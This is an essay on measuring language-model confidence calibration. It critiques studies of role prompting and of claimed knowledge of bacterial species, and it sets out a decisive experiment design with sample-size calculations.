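The timing of a confidence question can matter even more than its content. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested GPT-4o on 100 hard factual questions. When the model answered and stated its confidence together, it was 87% confident and 31% accurate, so it was overconfident by 56 points. When it estimated its score separately from answering, it expected 25% and got 36%, so it was underconfident by 11 points. (The paper gives an ECE of 0.06 for the separate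 estimate, which is impossible because ECE can't be smaller than the overall gap of 0.11.) Xia (2026), in *Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness*, similarly concludes that confidence estimates are often unstable when the prompt changes, so one prompt is not enough to establish an effect of familiarity.

### Changing perceived expertise

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning raised people's perceived expertise, and one can try to do the same with a model by telling it to act as an expert. Xu and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to answer science questions as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and to estimate separately how many of ten questions that person would get right. Accuracy was similar in every role, but the estimates were higher for experts and lower for laymen.

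This looks like a change in perceived expertise with knowledge held fixed, but the wording of the prompts undermines that reading. The prompt for answers told the model that it was an expert. The prompt for confidence described someone called "A" who was an expert and asked how many questions A could answer. The measure the researchers report is

$$(c_{\text{role}}-a_{\text{role}})-(c_{\text{self}}-a_{\text{self}})$$

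where $c$ is the estimated score and $a$ is the actual one. If accuracy is the same in both conditions, this is just $c_{\text{role}}-c_{\text{self}}$. A model that expects a physicist to beat a layman at physics is right about people, and its estimate need not reflect confidence in its own answers.

The study's prompts about race, gender and age did ask the model how many questions "you" can answer. Llama and Claude underestimated their scores for every group. The size of the underestimate varied with the role, but their accuracy changed little. GPT-4o's estimates were nearly the same for all groups. So a role can change some models' confidence in their own performance, although these roles had nothing to do with expertise.

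Assigning a model a role can also change its accuracy. *Prompting Science Report 4* (2025), from Wharton business school's AI research group GAIL, tested expert and non-expert roles on 198 PhD-level science questions and a second set of similar difficulty. Expert roles did not improve accuracy, but less knowledgeable roles often reduced it, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) also cites earlier work in which roles hurt performance on tasks that require retrieving facts. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) suggests that expert roles encourage more cautious language, which could make an answer sound less certain even if the model states a higher confidence number.

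A cleaner experiment would first collect the model's answers without assigning it a role. The researcher would then show the model each answer again, tell it either that it is an expert on the subject or that it knows little about the subject, and ask how likely the answer is to be right. Because the answers would already be fixed, the role could not affect accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used this method to test whether models are more confident in their own answers than in a user's. But even a large effect would show only that perceived expertise can change confidence, not that more training text makes a model perceive itself as an expert.

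### Claimed knowledge of bacteria

In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues asked models to rate their knowledge of thousands of real bacterial species as limited, moderate or extensive. They then correlated the ratings with the number of Google results for each species, a measure of coverage. They describe a model with a strong correlation as better calibrated.

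A model whose claims of knowledge match the Google counts may not be calibrated at all, because this comparison doesn't measure how accurately the model answers questions. Suppose two models both claim extensive knowledge of *E. coli* and limited knowledge of an obscure species, but one answers 90% of questions about *E. coli* correctly and the other 50%. Their claims match the Google counts equally well, but at most one of them can be calibrated if "extensive" means the same thing for both. A strong correlation would also appear if the models' claims depended only on how familiar a name looked, which might cause overconfidence.

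The project's other test is more informative about calibration. The researchers invented 200 names, so any claim to detailed knowledge of them was false. The best of 57 models claimed moderate or extensive knowledge in less than 1% of cases, and the worst did so in about 65%. Fifty of the names combined a real genus with an invented species, such as "Escherichia phantasmus", and another fifty were two random Latin words. If models claimed more knowledge of the names with a real genus, that would be good evidence that a familiar word can raise confidence without any knowledge to support it.

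To test calibration on real species, researchers would also need to score answers about them. The same team scores predictions of bacterial traits in *Evaluating LLM performance on fundamental microbial phenotype prediction*, so they could compare claimed knowledge with accuracy for each species. However, *Comparative Assessment of Large Language Models for Microbial Phenotype Annotation* notes that comprehensive data on such traits are sparse except for well-studied organisms. Accuracy would therefore be hardest to check on little-studied species, which matter most for the comparison.

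### A decisive experiment

A decisive experiment needs a model whose training text is public, such as OLMo, so that researchers can count the documents that support each fact instead of relying on page views. All the questions should ask for the same type of answer, such as a basketball player's birthplace. The researchers would choose some players who appear with their birthplace in many documents and others who appear with it in few.

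Researchers could vary difficulty separately from coverage by changing the wrong options. A question about a player is easier if the options are towns on four continents than if they are four towns in the same state. This gives four groups: well covered and easy, well covered and hard, sparse and easy, and sparse and hard. If the model is about as accurate on hard questions about well-covered players as on easy questions about obscure ones, researchers could compare overconfidence at equal accuracy without choosing questions by how the model answered them. They should also ask every question without options, since people rarely give a chatbot four answers to choose from.

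Counting all the documents that mention each player would allow another comparison, between famous and obscure players whose birthplaces are stated in equally few documents. If recognising a name inflates confidence, the model should be more overconfident about the famous players' birthplaces, even though its training data states them no more often.

The experiment should include both the base model and its fine-tuned versions, because Nakkiran and colleagues' theory covers only training that rewards accurate probabilities. They tested one of the theory's conditions by training a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, how the model would distribute its answers. Researchers could run this test separately on well-covered and sparsely covered facts. If an effect of familiarity appeared only in the fine-tuned versions, fine-tuning would be a more likely cause than the amount of text.

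Measuring token probability, stated confidence and agreement between samples would show whether the effect depends on the kind of confidence. Researchers would learn almost nothing about how confidence relates to errors from a model that gives almost every answer the same confidence. In Kumaran's study, for example, Gemma 4 31B gave 100% in more than 98% of its numerical ratings on one test. Researchers using log-odds would also have to cap these ratings, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite.

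Much of the data for a simpler version already exists. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks provide a confidence score and a correctness judgment for each question, which is all that standard calibration measures need. Researchers could add document counts and run the regression, but it would not separate coverage from difficulty. To show that coverage itself causes overconfidence, they would have to control coverage, for example by adding invented players to the training text once, ten times or a hundred times.

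### How many questions it needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect a 5-point difference in overconfidence between well-covered and sparse facts. They want an 80% chance of detecting it, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of questions needed in each group is

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{0.05^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of confidence minus correctness. If accuracy is 50% and confidence is nearly constant, $\sigma^2$ is 0.25 and $n$ is roughly 1,570. The number depends on how confidence varies:

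| Confidence at 50% accuracy | $\sigma^2$ | Questions per group |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly constant | 0.25 | 1,570 |
| Standard deviation of 20 points, perfectly calibrated | 0.21 | 1,320 |
| Standard deviation of 20 points, unrelated to correctness | 0.29 | 1,820 |

Four groups of 1,570 questions, or 6,280 in total, would be enough to detect a 5-point effect of coverage among easy and hard questions separately. Testing whether the effect differs by 5 points between easy and hard questions would take twice as many. Several questions about the same player would also provide less information than the same number about different players. With five questions per player and a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, each group would need about 2,200 questions, rather than 1,570.

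Most existing comparisons are far smaller. With 50 questions per group, as in *Confidence Bench*, and accuracy around 50%, a difference must be about 28 percentage points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 100 questions per group, the figure is about 20 points. A study that compares whole fields also needs many fields as well as many questions, because 1,000 questions about COBOL still cover only one rare programming language.

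The researchers should also publish their analysis plan before they see the results. The plan should specify how they will measure coverage, how they will treat 0% and 100% confidence, which measure of overconfidence is the main one, and which comparison will decide the question. Testing four measures of confidence on two versions of a model gives eight chances to find an effect. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be about 34%. A plan also makes a null result more useful. With 1,570 questions per group and no measured difference, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3.5 to +3.5 points, which would rule out a large effect of coverage in either direction.
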